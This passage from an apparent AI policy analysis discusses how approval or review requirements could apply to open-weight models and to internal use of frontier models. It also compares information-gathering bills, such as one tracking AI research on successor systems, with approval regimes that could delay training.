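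Start-ups that build on other companies' models would benefit more from a known release date than from an exemption, because they do not go through the review themselves.

Open-weight models are a harder case, since many small firms depend on them and nobody can recall them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but it could not have done the same to a model on thousands of private computers. This is a reason to check open-weight models more strictly before release than hosted services, which a regulator can stop later. The check would not affect capable weights that foreign companies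 have already published.

### Covering internal use

A rule meant to reduce the risks of the most capable models has to apply to them before release. Most current American proposals for this stage would have the government gather information rather than require its permission. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, co-led by Representative George Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which companies would report how they use AI to build new models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they would see more than a written report shows, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

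Requiring approval before training or internal use would burden companies much more than requiring it before release. A company waiting for permission to release a model can keep working on the next one, but a company waiting for permission to train cannot. Each delay would then add to the last, as it did for the hypothetical Chinese company that stopped work while it waited. Some supporters of approval would welcome these delays because they want capabilities to grow more slowly. Neither game licensing nor China's filing system provides evidence of the effects of such a requirement, since neither requires permission to develop a product.
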